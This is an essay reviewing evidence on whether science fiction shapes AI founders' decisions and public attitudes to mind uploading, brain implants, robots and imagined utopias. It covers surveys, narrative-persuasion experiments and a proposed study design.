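Records from the time of a decision would be better evidence than interviews given twenty years later. An example would be a diary entry or email in which a founder describes a plan, mentions a novel and then changes the plan. Historians can sometimes find such records. *A Humanities-Centered History of Early AI* (Wiscomb, 2021) used the papers of Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, to trace how literature influenced his life and work. Few living executives will open their files to a literary scholar, but lawsuits occasionally make such files public, as Musk's case against OpenAI did with emails from the company's early days.

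The evidence of influence would also be stronger if the decision contained a detail that was unlikely to have come from anywhere else. Wanting AI to cure diseases and end poverty isn't evidence of Banks's influence, because people wanted those things long before him. He would be a more plausible source if a company proposed to give every citizen a vote on everything and let a superintelligence carry out the result. We would still need to know what the company had planned before, and whether it had a more ordinary reason to change, such as money or a competitor. A choice that required the founder to give something up would be more convincing than one that also made him richer.

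One small case comes fairly close to showing that a novel led a researcher to start a project. Clarke wrote a novel about a space elevator, a cable that would haul cargo into orbit, and Dillon reports that it inspired Marvin Minsky to spend six months with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory trying to design the pulley, which didn't work. The project was specific and took up a busy man's time, and he had no obvious reason to pretend that a novel inspired it. However, the Russian engineer Yuri Artsutanov had published the idea in 1960, well before Clarke's novel, so Minsky could have learned of it elsewhere.

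## Surveys linking science fiction to approval of mind uploading and AI

Surveys can include people who never read or watch science fiction, unlike journalists' interviews with founders, which leave out those who never read Banks. Researchers in the United States and Finland have asked members of the public about both science fiction and mind uploading, and each time the people who were keener on science fiction approved more of the technology. The difference is moderate, and it isn't clear that science fiction caused it.

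### Why a grim story might raise support

Researchers who expect science fiction to change attitudes usually start from cultivation theory, which holds that long exposure to a medium or genre gradually shifts beliefs towards what it portrays. George Gerbner and his colleagues developed the theory in the 1970s to explain the influence of American television. They argued that heavy viewers come to think the world resembles television and, for instance, overestimate how common violence is. Later researchers applied the theory to individual genres, since hospital dramas and space adventures portray the world differently.

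Science fiction doesn't give a consistent picture of uploading. *Black Mirror* has shown two lovers driving off into an endless sunset, but also a digital copy of a woman tortured with boredom until she agrees to do the housework. Such stories might cancel out if viewers simply absorbed the mood of each one, but Brewer and Cuddy, in *Who thinks we’ll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?*, predicted that people who watched more science fiction would be more in favour of uploading.

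They took their reason from David Kirby, who studies science in films. Kirby argues that a film can work as a prototype by showing an audience a technology that functions and that people need. This can create excitement even if the plot is frightening. His example is *The Lawnmower Man*, a 1992 horror film about virtual reality that made people more enthusiastic about developing it. Similarly, the copying process in "White Christmas" works well even though the copy suffers, so a viewer could conclude that the technology is impressive and blame the suffering on the technician's cruelty.

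This is plausible, but if both cheerful and grim stories raise support, it is hard to think of a film that would count against the theory. Studies of television as a whole have the same problem, since researchers have linked heavy viewing both to reservations about science and to faith in its promise, according to Brewer and Cuddy.

### A survey of 1,015 Americans

The survey firm Qualtrics put Brewer and Cuddy's questions to 1,015 American adults in February 2024, using quotas for gender, age, race, education, income and region. Respondents said how often they watched "science fiction movies or television shows", on a scale from 0 (less than a few times a month) to 3 (nearly every day). They then rated their support for "developing technology for uploading human minds to a computer system", from 0 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support), and how likely people were to develop it, from 0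 (very unlikely) to 3 (very likely). They also answered the same two questions about terraforming, defined as "transforming the environments of other planets so that humans can live on them".

Average support was 1.72 for uploading, slightly on the opposed side of the midpoint, and 2.28 for terraforming. Respondents thought the two about equally likely, rating uploading 1.76 out of 3 and terraforming 1.72, so on average they leaned towards expecting uploading even though they slightly opposed developing it. The likelihood question set no deadline, so people who answered "very likely" may have had very different dates in mind, such as 2050 or 3000.

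People who watch a lot of science fiction may differ from others in many ways, so Brewer and Cuddy adjusted for age, gender, race and ethnicity, education, income, political ideology, the importance of religion, and total hours of television and films. They also asked how closely people followed news about science and technology. They asked those who watched science fiction at least a few times a month how mentally and emotionally immersed they felt. Psychologists call this narrative transportation, and Brewer and Cuddy thought it might connect watching to attitudes.

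The table shows the change in each answer associated with a one-step increase on each scale. The total for viewing combines its direct link to each answer with its indirect link through immersion.

| Answer | Viewing, direct | Viewing, total | Immersion | Science news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for uploading (0–4) | .27 | .31 | Not significant | .42 |
| Support for terraforming (0–4) | Not significant | .16 | .20 | .41 |
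| Uploading is likely (0–3) | Not significant | Not significant | .09 | .29 |
| Terraforming is likely (0–3) | Not significant | .08 | .16 | .29 |

These figures are in points on the original scales, which is how PROCESS, the statistical program Brewer and Cuddy used, normally reports them. The most frequent viewers are three steps above the least frequent, so they would score about 0.9 points higher on support for uploading. (If the figures were standardised, the gap would be about 1.2 points.) Working from the averages, an otherwise typical person who rarely watches science fiction would score about 1.3, which is mild opposition, and one who watches it nearly every day would score about 2.25, just past neutral. This difference would be of little use for guessing any one person's opinion, since individual answers had a standard deviation of nearly 1.4 points.

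Viewing had no significant total link with thinking that uploading was likely. There was a small link of .06 through immersion, but its margin of error ran from almost zero to .13. Frequent viewers therefore approved of uploading more but were not clearly more likely to expect it. This is slightly awkward for cultivation theory, which began as a theory about what people think the world is like but here fits their approval better than their expectations. The result would also surprise anyone who mainly worries that films mislead people about what engineers can do.

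Viewing science fiction mattered directly for attitudes to uploading, but it seemed to affect attitudes to terraforming through immersion. This contrast deserves less weight because Brewer and Cuddy gave respondents who rarely watched science fiction an immersion score of zero without asking them the immersion questions. The score therefore partly measures whether a person watches science fiction, which makes viewing and immersion hard to separate.

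Science news was more strongly linked than science fiction to all four answers. People who followed it very closely would score about 1.3 points higher on support for uploading, and 0.9 points higher on its likelihood, than people who didn't follow it at all. Brewer and Cuddy suggest that news reports make uploading seem feasible, and quote a 2022 CNBC story in which Musk says that something like it may be possible. Their other example is a *New York Times* article about a map of a fly's neurons, but it appeared in October 2024, eight months after respondents took the survey.

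People who already like technology presumably also read more about it, so news may have changed few minds. But Brewer and Cuddy adjusted for answers to the news question, so the .31 for fiction can't simply reflect the kind of interest in technology that makes people follow the news. Total viewing of television and films did not correlate significantly with any of the four answers, which suggests that genre matters more than viewing time.

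Men supported uploading more than women did but were no more likely to expect it. Older people supported it less and were less likely to expect it. Political ideology and religion made no significant difference, which is unexpected because uploading is meant to offer life after death.

### The scientist who falls to the floor

In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018) asked 952 people across four studies to judge a particular upload. The participants were 268 Americans recruited online in the first study, 160 and 221 visitors to a large public library in Espoo, near Helsinki, in the next two, and 303 people reached through Finnish student associations in the last.

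All participants read a version of Moravec's gradual transfer, with tiny machines in place of the robot surgeon. A scientist injects himself with the machines, which replace his neurons one by one. When they finish, his body falls limp to the floor and he wakes up inside a computer.

Participants rated statements such as "There was nothing wrong with the scientist's actions" and "What the scientist did should be illegal", mostly from 1 to 7. They had already completed a science fiction hobbyism scale of twelve statements, such as "I consider myself a major consumer of science fiction", also rated from 1 to 7.

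People with higher hobbyism scores approved more in all four studies. After Laakasuo and colleagues adjusted for the other factors that mattered, each extra point of hobbyism was associated with 0.10 points less disapproval among the Americans and 0.21 to 0.29 points more approval in the Finnish groups. People at the top and bottom of the hobbyism scale would therefore differ by about 0.6 to 1.7 points out of a possible six. The link is unlikely to be a fluke, because it appeared in two countries, both online and in a library.

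But the questions were about whether the scientist did wrong. Someone might think he should be free to do as he likes with his own brain and still be horrified at the thought of joining him. Uploading also works in the story, so the answers don't show whether participants believed it would work in reality. Participants also didn't have to say whether they would like to live in a society of uploads, which is a larger question than whether to punish one scientist.

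The order of the questions may have exaggerated the link. Participants rated a dozen statements about loving science fiction just before they read a science fiction story, which may have made them more forgiving towards its hero. Putting the hobbyism scale last for half the participants would have been an easy way to check.

### Disgust, death and the soul

Approval was also linked to traits other than interest in science fiction. People who valued purity, for instance by agreeing that chastity is an important virtue, condemned the scientist more in all four studies. People who scored high on sexual disgust, who are bothered by things like hearing two strangers have sex, also condemned the scientist more in the two studies that measured it. Disgust at germs and dirt made no difference. The links with purity and sexual disgust were about as strong as the one with science fiction. Laakasuo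 and colleagues suggest that people prone to sexual disgust dislike seeing a person treated as an object, and that uploading may seem to treat the mind this way.

The researchers suspected that the needle might be putting people off, so in the later studies the scientist swallowed the machines in a capsule, but the results hardly changed.

In the second library study, people who feared death more also approved more of the upload, perhaps because they saw it as a way to go on living. This link was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included sexual disgust. The study's result on suicide is hard to interpret. The paper reports that people who condemn suicide approved more of uploading, but it also describes a scale on which high scores mean accepting suicide, with statements such as "People should have the right to take their own lives". If that description is right, the result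 is reversed and people who accept suicide approved more of uploading, which would be less surprising.

Laakasuo and colleagues also tested several rival explanations. Education made no significant difference, nor did skill at reading emotions in photographs of people's eyes. A rational style of thinking seemed to go with approval among the Americans, but the link disappeared after the researchers adjusted for purity. In the first library study, none of six broad personality traits predicted approval, including openness to experience, which covers curiosity and imagination. The result for openness matters because curious people may be drawn to both science fiction and uploading. But with only 160 participants, the study would have missed a weak correlation of 0.15 about half the time.

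The two library studies also included small experiments in which participants read different versions of the story. In the first, the scientist's mind went into a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee. In the second, his heart either stopped or kept beating, and the story either described how he felt afterwards or left it out. None of these changes detectably affected approval. That includes the description of his feelings, even though "San Junipero" and "White Christmas" depend heavily on how the uploads feel. But the description was only a line or two, while "San Junipero" spends an hour with Yorkie and Kelly. None of the versions varied who controlled the computer or whether the scientist could leave, though in fiction these seem to matter more than almost anything else.

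Three years later, Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021), in *The dark path to eternal life*, gave 1,007 English speakers a similar story, this time based on an online text by Yudkowsky. They wanted to know whether uploading appeals to callous or selfish people, as some writers on AI safety feared. They had predicted that psychopathy would go with approval, but the link was weak and depended on how they set up the analysis. They then tried Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for one's own ends, and found a more reliable link. Its correlation with approval was 0.18, so it accounts for about 3 per cent of the differences in approval between people. They present this as support for the fear, but approving of a fictional scientist does not show that someone would scheme to be the first person uploaded.

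The 2021 analysis left out science fiction because including it would have required a much larger sample, so it can't show whether manipulative participants were also science fiction fans. Sexual disgust had the strongest correlation of the traits in the analysis, at −0.32.

Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023), in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, used further answers from the same 1,007 people, so this was not a new test of the earlier results. On the seven-point scale, average approval of mind uploading was 4.58 among people who thought the soul or personality ends at death, 4.21 among the uncertain, and 3.91 among those who believed in some kind of afterlife. People who felt that their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things also approved less. Perhaps people who already expect to survive death, or feel that their lives have lasting significance, see less need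 for uploading.

The 2018 studies found that science fiction fans approve of uploading more than other people do. They didn't track whether people's approval changed as they became fans or stopped being fans, so they don't establish the 2023 paper's claim, in its summary of earlier work, that exposure to science fiction "increases" acceptance of uploading.

### Brain implants and better memories

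Brain implants already exist as medical devices, so attitudes to them are less hypothetical. *Treatments approved, boosts eschewed* (Koverola, Kunnari and colleagues, 2022) reports six experiments in which people judged stories about implants that affected memory, intelligence or emotional stability. Most approved of an implant that cured an ailment and even of one that raised somebody to the best normal human level. They objected more when it made the person superhuman. People with more exposure to science fiction approved of implants more.

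The experimenters varied how powerful the implants were, so they could show that superhuman powers caused some of the opposition. The link to science fiction is a correlation, like the others, because they didn't choose who had grown up with it.

In *Individual differences and motives for the acceptance of cognitive enhancement*, Grinschgl, Kohlmeier and Neubauer (2026) asked whether people would be willing to use cognitive enhancement themselves, which is closer to asking what they want. They ran two laboratory studies, with 203 and 197 participants. Participants much preferred active methods, such as memory exercises and brain-training games, to passive ones, such as drugs, implants and gene editing. In both studies, people who were more interested in science fiction were slightly more willing to use enhancement. Intelligence and personality were not consistently linked to willingness.

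In an earlier online survey, Grinschgl and colleagues found that science fiction fans were more willing to use the active methods as well as the passive ones. The content of the stories doesn't easily explain this, since films often feature implants and altered genes but rarely show anyone doing memory exercises on a phone. A general interest in science or self-improvement would explain it better. In the 2026 research, interest in science fiction correlated at 0.56 with "investigative" interests, meaning a liking for scientific and analytical problems.

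The researchers also asked participants to explain their answers. Few mentioned science fiction, and most of those who did were rejecting passive methods. So a frightening film can apparently give someone a reason to refuse an implant, even though science fiction fans as a group are slightly more willing to have one. Kirby's argument that frightening films create enthusiasm may not apply to these participants, though it may be right about many other viewers.

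### Robots and AI

The link between science fiction and attitudes to robots and AI varies with the technology. Brewer and Cuddy cite 2018 research by Young and Carpenter on autonomous weapons, or "killer robots", which found that people who watched more science fiction had more reservations about developments in robotics. Brewer and Cuddy also cite a 2024 study in which science fiction was associated with support for robotic space probes.

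Brewer and four colleagues reported in 2022 that Americans who consumed more science fiction were more supportive of AI in general. Brewer and Cuddy cite a 2022 study by Nader and colleagues as also finding a link between science fiction viewing and attitudes to AI, but they don't say whether viewers were more or less favourable. Other surveys have found greater support among science fiction audiences for therapeutic cloning and gene editing, although films seldom portray either technology favourably.

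Films often show AI killing people, which counts against explaining these results by saying that science fiction makes people keener on a technology unless films show it killing them. The wording of the questions may matter most. A question about "artificial intelligence" may bring to mind medical scans or phone assistants, while one about armed robots focuses attention on weapons. Science fiction fans might, without contradiction, like new technology in general but dislike weapons that choose their own targets.

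The 2022 studies of AI also predate ChatGPT, which came out at the end of that November. More than a billion people now use AI, and someone who uses it every day at work needs films less to form an opinion of it. The link with science fiction may have weakened since then, or fans may have become early users and formed stronger views for or against AI. Nobody has been uploaded, so answers about uploading may still depend more on fiction.

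None of these surveys asked about superintelligence. A respondent could be enthusiastic about AI that reads X-rays because it leaves the doctor in charge, and still might not want to live under a superintelligence like the Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels.

### Which came first

Brewer and Cuddy accept that a single survey can't show whether the viewing or the approval came first, but they say few people probably have opinions about uploading strong enough to affect what they watch. That seems right about uploading in particular. However, a child who likes machines or is bored by the present may pick up science fiction, and thirty years later approve of uploading, for that same reason, without any story having changed their mind.

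In Brewer and Cuddy's survey, the total link between watching science fiction and supporting uploading, expressed as a correlation, is about 0.23. Suppose that watching has no effect, and that one unmeasured trait leads people both to watch science fiction and to support uploading. The correlation this trait produces between watching and support is the product of its correlations with each. By this rough calculation, a trait that correlated at about 0.5 with each, after adjusting for everything Brewer and Cuddy measured, would explain the whole result.

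Correlations that large are uncommon in research on attitudes. One example is the 0.56 correlation between science fiction and investigative interests, although it comes from different people and a different measure of science fiction. Investigative interests may not predict support for uploading nearly as strongly, since they only partly predicted willingness to use other kinds of enhancement. Brewer and Cuddy's adjustment for science news would also have removed some of the influence of these interests. Several weaker traits could together have the same effect, and openness remains a candidate. It made no difference in the Espoo library, but it was associated with accepting active methods in the earlier survey by Grinschgl and colleagues.

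Researchers could learn more by questioning the same people repeatedly over several years. Lee and Niederdeppe used repeated questioning in 2010 to study whether local television news makes people fatalistic about preventing cancer. If teenagers who took up science fiction at fourteen were no keener on uploading than their classmates then, but were keener at twenty, the fiction would be a more likely cause. Repeated surveys would show whether the interest in science fiction or the approval of uploading came first, but they wouldn't rule out every other explanation, because a teenager might take up science fiction and physics in the same year.

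These surveys also provide little evidence about novels. Brewer and Cuddy asked only about films and television, where much of the science fiction is about superheroes and space battles and has nothing to do with uploading. The hobbyism scale measures enthusiasm for science fiction in general, so a *Star Wars* collector and a devoted reader of Egan can get the same score. Brooks, Rehbein and colleagues state that transhumanism has support among younger men and people engaged in science fiction literature. But one of the two works they cite for this is the research on brain implants by Koverola and colleagues, whose summary refers to exposure to science fiction without singling out books.

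A novel takes longer to read than a film does to watch and usually contains more explanation, so it might have a larger effect on the few people who read it. A survey could test this by asking which books people had read and at what age, but it would have to be very large or deliberately seek out readers. If one American adult in two hundred has read *Diaspora*, a sample the size of Brewer and Cuddy's would include about five people who had read it.

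## Experiments on whether stories change beliefs and attitudes

Experiments avoid the surveys' problem of telling whether the stories or the approval came first, because they assign stories to people at random. Psychologists have run such experiments since about 1990, but mostly with stories about murders and kidnappings, and seldom with anything resembling a superintelligence or an upload.

### Getting lost in a story

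Much of this research relies on the idea of narrative transportation, or absorption in a story. The psychologist Richard Gerrig compared a reader to a traveller who goes some distance from home, loses touch with parts of it, and comes back slightly changed. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, turned this comparison into a theory of persuasion. Someone reading an editorial weighs its arguments and thinks of objections, but a reader absorbed in a story is following the plot, so has less attention to spare for objections and may not want to stop to make them. Green and Brock also thought that a vivid story can work somewhat like personal experience, and that readers are influenced by characters they have come to like.

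This might be why readers of *Permutation City* so easily take it for granted that Durham's Copy has feelings.

To measure transportation, Green and Brock asked students to rate 15 statements from 1 to 7, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it". In three of their experiments, the students read "Murder at the Mall", a nine-page adaptation of a true account in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death. Across the three experiments, the more absorbed students tended to give answers that fitted the story, rating stabbings as more common and the world as less just. The differences were small. In the first experiment, which had 97 participants, two questions about how often people get stabbed were scored together on a scale from 2 to 16. The more absorbed half averaged 11.4 and the less absorbed half 10.3.

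In the second experiment, students went back through the story and circled anything that rang false. The more absorbed readers circled about four things on average, and the others between ten and eleven. This fits the theory that absorption suppresses objections, but the objections may have come first, since someone who keeps noticing false notes will find it hard to become absorbed.

The fourth experiment addressed this by varying how absorbed people were. The students read "Two Were Left", about a starving boy and his dog on an iceberg, neither of whom can bring himself to eat the other. Some read it normally, while others had to look for words too hard for a fourth-grader (aged nine or ten). Those looking for hard words reported less absorption and agreed slightly less with statements about loyalty and friendship, averaging 4.65 out of 7 compared with 4.86 for those who read normally.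 People who had read an unrelated story or none averaged 4.50.

The story changed the beliefs people reported, and it changed them less among the distracted readers. Absorption may not be the reason, since the distracted readers, who were looking for hard words, may have taken in less of the plot. When Green and Brock adjusted for how well readers recognised facts from the story, the difference in beliefs between the two groups was no longer statistically significant, though it remained significant when they used another measure of comprehension. Green and Appel's (2024) review still lists reduced resistance as one of the processes that may follow from transportation, the term for absorption in a story.

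### Labelling a story as fiction

Green and Brock told some students that "Murder at the Mall" was a newspaper report, others that it was a short story from a fiction magazine, and a third group that it was a doctor's dream. These labels made no reliable difference to how absorbed the students were or to what they believed afterwards.

In the first experiment, though, many of the students, 32 in all, got the label wrong or said they didn't know it. So before the iceberg story, Green and Brock had everyone circle "fiction" or "nonfiction" and then told them the correct answer. Nearly all of them remembered the label this time, but it still made no difference.

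The result is less alarming than it may sound, because a reader can know that a particular murder never happened and still think that such murders do happen. "Murder at the Mall" was also plausible under either label because it was true, whereas readers can tell without a label that *Diaspora* is fiction. *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, describes experiments in which David Rapp and his colleagues put the same information into fantastic and ordinary stories. People used information from the fantastic stories to answer questions about the real world, but less than they did with the ordinary ones. Egan's novel may therefore influence readers' beliefs about the real world somewhat less than a realistic thriller would.

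### Picking up false facts

Stories also contain remarks about the real world that have little to do with the plot. Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, gave people short stories containing such remarks and then a general knowledge test. In experiments of this kind, a story about an art thief might correctly mention that the capital of Kentucky is Frankfort, or wrongly that it is Louisville. People who read the correct version do better on the test, and people who read the wrong version often answer "Louisville".

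*Learning errors from fiction* (2006) found that warning students that the stories contained errors did not reduce their reliance on them. Giving students easier stories, which should have left more attention for checking, didn't help either. In *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013), people repeated errors from stories even on questions they had earlier answered correctly with the highest level of confidence.

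These results are striking, but people who give the first answer that comes to mind in a quiz may not hold it as a conviction. *Learning misinformation from fictional sources* raises the possibility that readers absorbed in a plot are less likely to notice errors, but also less likely to remember minor details. Readers are probably most likely to accept false claims when they have no way to check them. *Diaspora*, for example, mixes real geometry with an invented theory of particles, and few readers could tell them apart.

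In *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, Appel and Richter (2007) tested whether such errors fade. They had 58 people in Cologne read a story about a student's kidnapping, in which the characters make eight true claims about the real world and eight false ones, such as that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. Another 23 people read part of an unrelated novel. Half the participants rated their agreement with the claims on a nine-point scale straight away, and the other half did so two weeks later.

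Compared with people who had read the unrelated novel, those who read false claims moved away from the truth by 0.34 points when asked immediately and by 0.61 points after two weeks. True claims made no significant difference at either time. Appel and Richter call the growth in persuasion over time a sleeper effect. They attribute this to people forgetting where they read a claim sooner than they forget the claim itself, so that they gradually stop associating it with fiction. *Memory of fictional information* (2023) argues that memory for sources cannot by itself explain how people keep fact and fiction apart, so this may be only part of the explanation.

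The evidence that the effect grew is also weaker than the title of Appel and Richter's paper suggests. The gap between the effects of true and false claims grew significantly, but the effect of the false claims alone was 0.27 points larger after two weeks. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that a difference of that size between two groups of 29 could easily be chance. The experiment does show that the false beliefs persisted for two weeks.

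### The average effect and some failures

In 2016, Kurt Braddock and James Dillard combined the results of dozens of experiments on narrative persuasion. They found an average correlation of 0.17 between receiving a story and holding beliefs that agreed with it, and 0.19 for attitudes. An effect of this size is about a third of a standard deviation, a change most readers would not notice in themselves. If a story about uploading worked as well as the average story in their analysis, a typical reader would end up more favourable to uploading than about 63 per cent of people who hadn't read it. If the story had no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent.

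Many of the stories in this research were written or chosen to persuade, for instance to get people to attend a medical screening. The average effect may therefore overstate how much a novel written mainly to entertain changes readers' views. It may also understate the effect, because a novelist can have 400 pages to influence the reader.

Some findings in this field have not been replicated. In one early experiment, students resisted false claims better when the story took place at their own university, which suggested that people are more careful about familiar places. Appel and Richter report that later researchers could not reproduce this and found persuasion in both settings. In a better-known case, David Kidd and Emanuele Castano reported in 2013 that reading a few pages of literary fiction made people better at recognising emotions in photographs of eyes. Three years later, Maria Eugenia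 Panero and colleagues repeated the test with nearly 800 people and found no such improvement. The studies of persuasion have a longer record of agreement, but many are as small as the ones that failed to replicate.

### Meeting a robot after reading about it

The Telenoid is a pale, child-sized robot with a human face and stumps for limbs, which many people find creepy. In *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015), Martina Mara and Markus Appel describe an experiment in which 75 people met one at a technology museum in Austria. They first read a short story with the Telenoid as its main character, a factual leaflet about it, or nothing. According to OnFiction's *Research Bulletin* (2015), the robot's operator didn't know what each participant had read.

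The people who had read the story found the Telenoid robot less eerie, more appealing and more human than the others did. The leaflet didn't have this effect, so merely learning about the robot was not enough. This is one of the few experiments in which people read science fiction and then encountered the actual machine, and it supports the suspicion that a likeable character can make a strange technology feel acceptable. But the Telenoid only passes on the voice and movements of a human operator, so participants were getting used to a communication device, not a machine that thinks. Feeling comfortable with it for a few minutes also doesn't show that they would want to live with it.

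In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel and colleagues studied what people want. They randomly assigned students to watch either *Robot and Frank*, a 2012 film about an ageing jewel thief and the robot that looks after him, or a film about a man who claims to have built a time machine. After the film, and again about two weeks later, the 56 students in the final analysis answered questions about using robots to care for the elderly.

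Students who had seen *Robot and Frank* had a much clearer idea of what robots like the one in the film could do, by a full point on a five-point scale, and still did at the follow-up. But they were not detectably more willing to use one. The estimated difference was 0.16 points, and the sample was so small that the true difference could have been anything from a decrease of about a third of a point to an increase of two-thirds.

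Appel and colleagues put more weight on an indirect effect. The film gave people a clearer idea of the robots, people with a clearer idea felt that the robots fitted better with their own lives, and people who felt this were more willing to use one. However, the researchers randomised only who saw which film, so the later links are correlations. Someone who already liked the idea of a robot carer might well have found it easier to imagine one.

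One would expect this difference between the two results if films are better at showing what a machine might do than at making people want it. The study can't show whether the film made robots seem more likely, because everyone was told in the questionnaire that robots would be in wide use within a few years.

Stories about hostile machines may affect only some people. Writing for the political science site Good Authority, Calvert Jones and Celia Paris mention another finding from Young and Carpenter's work on "killer robots". Science fiction about such weapons did not affect the attitudes of the general population, but it did appear to influence people who consumed a lot of the genre. Perhaps a brief reminder of *The Terminator* affects only people who have already seen many robot films.

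### Rebellion and *The Hunger Games*

Jones and Paris ran larger experiments on dystopian fiction. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), they had some people read an extract from *The Hunger Games*, in which a cruel government makes children fight to the death on television, and then watch scenes from the film. Others read and watched nothing. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100, using a slider, how justified various actions are if a government "is perceived as unjust".

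Across Jones and Paris's three experiments combined, people who had seen *The Hunger Games* gave violent protest an average rating of 27, compared with 21 among those who had seen nothing. For armed rebellion, the averages were 27 and 20. Ratings of civil disobedience, which most people already considered fairly justifiable, did not change. Those who had seen the story therefore rated violence as slightly more justifiable, but their average was still well towards the "never justifiable" end of the scale.

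The comparisons make these experiments unusually informative. In the first, an extract from *Divergent*, another dystopian series, had a similar effect, so the result didn't depend on one book. In the second, Jones and Paris showed some people violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films, about street racers and criminals, and found no significant increase in support for political violence. In the third, one group read and watched real news about Thai protesters facing tear gas and water cannon. The news had little effect, and people who had seen the fiction were more willing to justify violence than those who had seen the news. That difference is less certain because each group had only about a hundred people and Jones and Paris used a one-sided test, which makes statistical significance easier to reach.

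Jones and Paris found no loss of trust in politicians. People who had just watched a fictional government murder children rated their trust in real politicians at 39 out of 100, compared with 37 for those who hadn't. The story seems to have slightly changed what people thought would be right under a tyranny, without convincing them that they lived under one.

This matters for stories about superintelligence, because a reader of the Culture novels could similarly come to think that life under the Minds would be good without expecting anything like the Minds to exist. Another possible explanation is that people asked about an unjust government straight after watching *The Hunger Games* pictured the one in the film, while the other participants pictured something milder. In that case, the viewers' principles might not have changed at all.

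### Two climate stories, a month later

Critics and novelists have often said that fiction can help with climate change by making people care about it. Matthew Schneider-Mayerson, a literary scholar at Colby College, pointed out in Literary Hub's *On the False Promise of Climate Fiction* that this is an empirical claim, and set out to test it.

In *Environmental Literature as Persuasion*, Schneider-Mayerson, Gustafson and colleagues (2020) tested whether climate fiction changes readers' beliefs and attitudes about global warming. They divided more than 2,000 Americans into three groups, according to Colby News' *Does Climate Fiction (and Filmmaking) Work?*. One group read a story by Helen Simpson in which a sceptical businessman talks to a climate scientist. Another read Paolo Bacigalupi's "The Tamarisk Hunter", set in an American West that is running out of water. The third was a comparison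 group. The climate stories had small positive effects on several beliefs and attitudes immediately after reading, but these effects were no longer statistically significant a month later.

This is hard to reconcile with a general rule that fiction's influence grows over time. Appel and Richter waited only two weeks, and they asked about minor facts that participants would rarely have had reason to think about in the meantime. Americans hear about climate change constantly, and many had firm opinions before they read either story. Uploading falls between these two cases. Most people have no settled opinion of it and won't hear much about it in the following month, so an impression from a story might last longer. But people argue about uploading once it comes up, and those arguments could undo the story's effect. Of the two studies, the one with more than 2,000 participants deserves more weight.

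If a science fiction story influences readers for only a few weeks, reading one might have no lasting effect, but someone who reads another every few weeks could be influenced more or less continuously.

### How to test stories about uploading

None of these experiments used fiction by Banks or Egan, and none measured separately whether readers thought a technology was possible, likely or good. An experiment that did so would be fairly inexpensive to run.

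Researchers would first write two versions of a story about a woman who wakes up as an upload, keeping the scanner, the computer and her first morning the same in both. One group would read a version in which she can leave whenever she likes and settles into a happy life with friends. A second group would read a version in which she finds that she can't leave and that the company running her has made copies to sell. A third group would read a factual article about the technology, and a fourth would read an unrelated story. Researchers should use several such pairs of stories, since the peculiarities of a single story might affect the results. One pair might describe a city run by a superintelligence that is kind in one version and manipulative in the other.

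Everyone would then answer four questions about the real world, in random order: whether a computer could ever run a particular person's mind, the percentage chance that somebody will do it by 2100, whether they would want it for themselves, and whether it would be good if most people lived that way. The last two are separate because someone might want to be uploaded and still dislike the idea of a mass upload. To avoid the problem with *The Hunger Games*, the researchers should also ask people to describe the uploaded life they had in mind when they answered. If they all describe the woman in the story, the story may have changed how they imagine uploading without changing their values.

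The two versions would also test David Kirby's idea that even a frightening film can create enthusiasm for a technology. If he is right, readers of the grim story should support developing uploading more than readers of the unrelated one. If they support it less but think it more likely, the story has made uploading more believable without making it attractive.

A better experiment would also ask for people's opinions some weeks beforehand, hidden among questions about other subjects. Green and Brock did something like this in a small additional study, and found that students' earlier beliefs did not predict how absorbed they became in the story. The same people should then answer again after three and six months, in a survey that doesn't mention the story.

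The follow-up makes these experiments expensive because an effect that has faded takes more participants to detect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of a third of a standard deviation, researchers need about 140 people in each group. If the effect shrank to a third of that size by the follow-up, they would need nearly 1,300 in each group, plus extra people to replace those who stop replying.

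Using the actual novels would be more realistic but harder. Researchers could mail free copies of *Diaspora* to half of a large group of volunteers, but many would go unread. Comparing only those who finished with everyone else would bring back the problem of self-selection, since people who finish *Diaspora* are unusual. The fair comparison is between everyone who was sent the book and everyone who wasn't. If one person in three read it and only those readers changed their minds, the average effect would again be a third as large, and each group would need nearly 1,300 people.

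## Which imagined societies people prefer

People who finish *Diaspora* or would happily move to the Culture may also have unusual preferences about the future. Psychologists and pollsters have asked broader groups what sort of society they want, but they nearly always describe the options in a few sentences and never use a novel.

### A green city and a rich one

*Greens or space invaders* (Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) compares two kinds of utopia that scholars often find in modern writing. In a Sci-Fi utopia, technology produces enough that nobody goes without, while in a Green utopia, people live within limits and share what there is. The title uses the critic John Carey's names for the two camps.

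The researchers recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and randomly assigned each a description of a city, about seventy words long. The Green text describes an ecologically friendly city with clean energy and no pollution. Its people look after plant and animal habitats, and there is "just enough to share so that nobody lives in poverty". The Sci-Fi text describes a technologically advanced city with immense sources of energy, where computers, robots and appliances "fulfil almost every possible human need and desire" and everyone has access to material wealth. Participants imagined life in their city as vividly as they could and wrote a few sentences about it. A third group wrote about an ordinary day in their own lives.

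In the first study, which had 124 participants, the Green city scored 5.02 out of 7 for appeal and the Sci-Fi city 4.50, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second, with 288 participants, the gap was wider, at 5.54 against 4.25. If one person were picked at random from each group, there would be about a 70 per cent chance that the one who had imagined the Green city liked it more than the other liked the Sci-Fi city.

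The Sci-Fi city still scored slightly above the scale's midpoint. Opinions of it varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about two points in both studies, so quite a few people must have liked it very much.

Participants in the first study also rated what life in the city would be like. They expected the Green city to have warmer, happier and less anxious people, and more peace and fairness, than the Sci-Fi city. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each person liked the city. They even expected life in the Sci-Fi city to be less warm than their own ordinary lives. Neither city had a clear overall advantage in competence.

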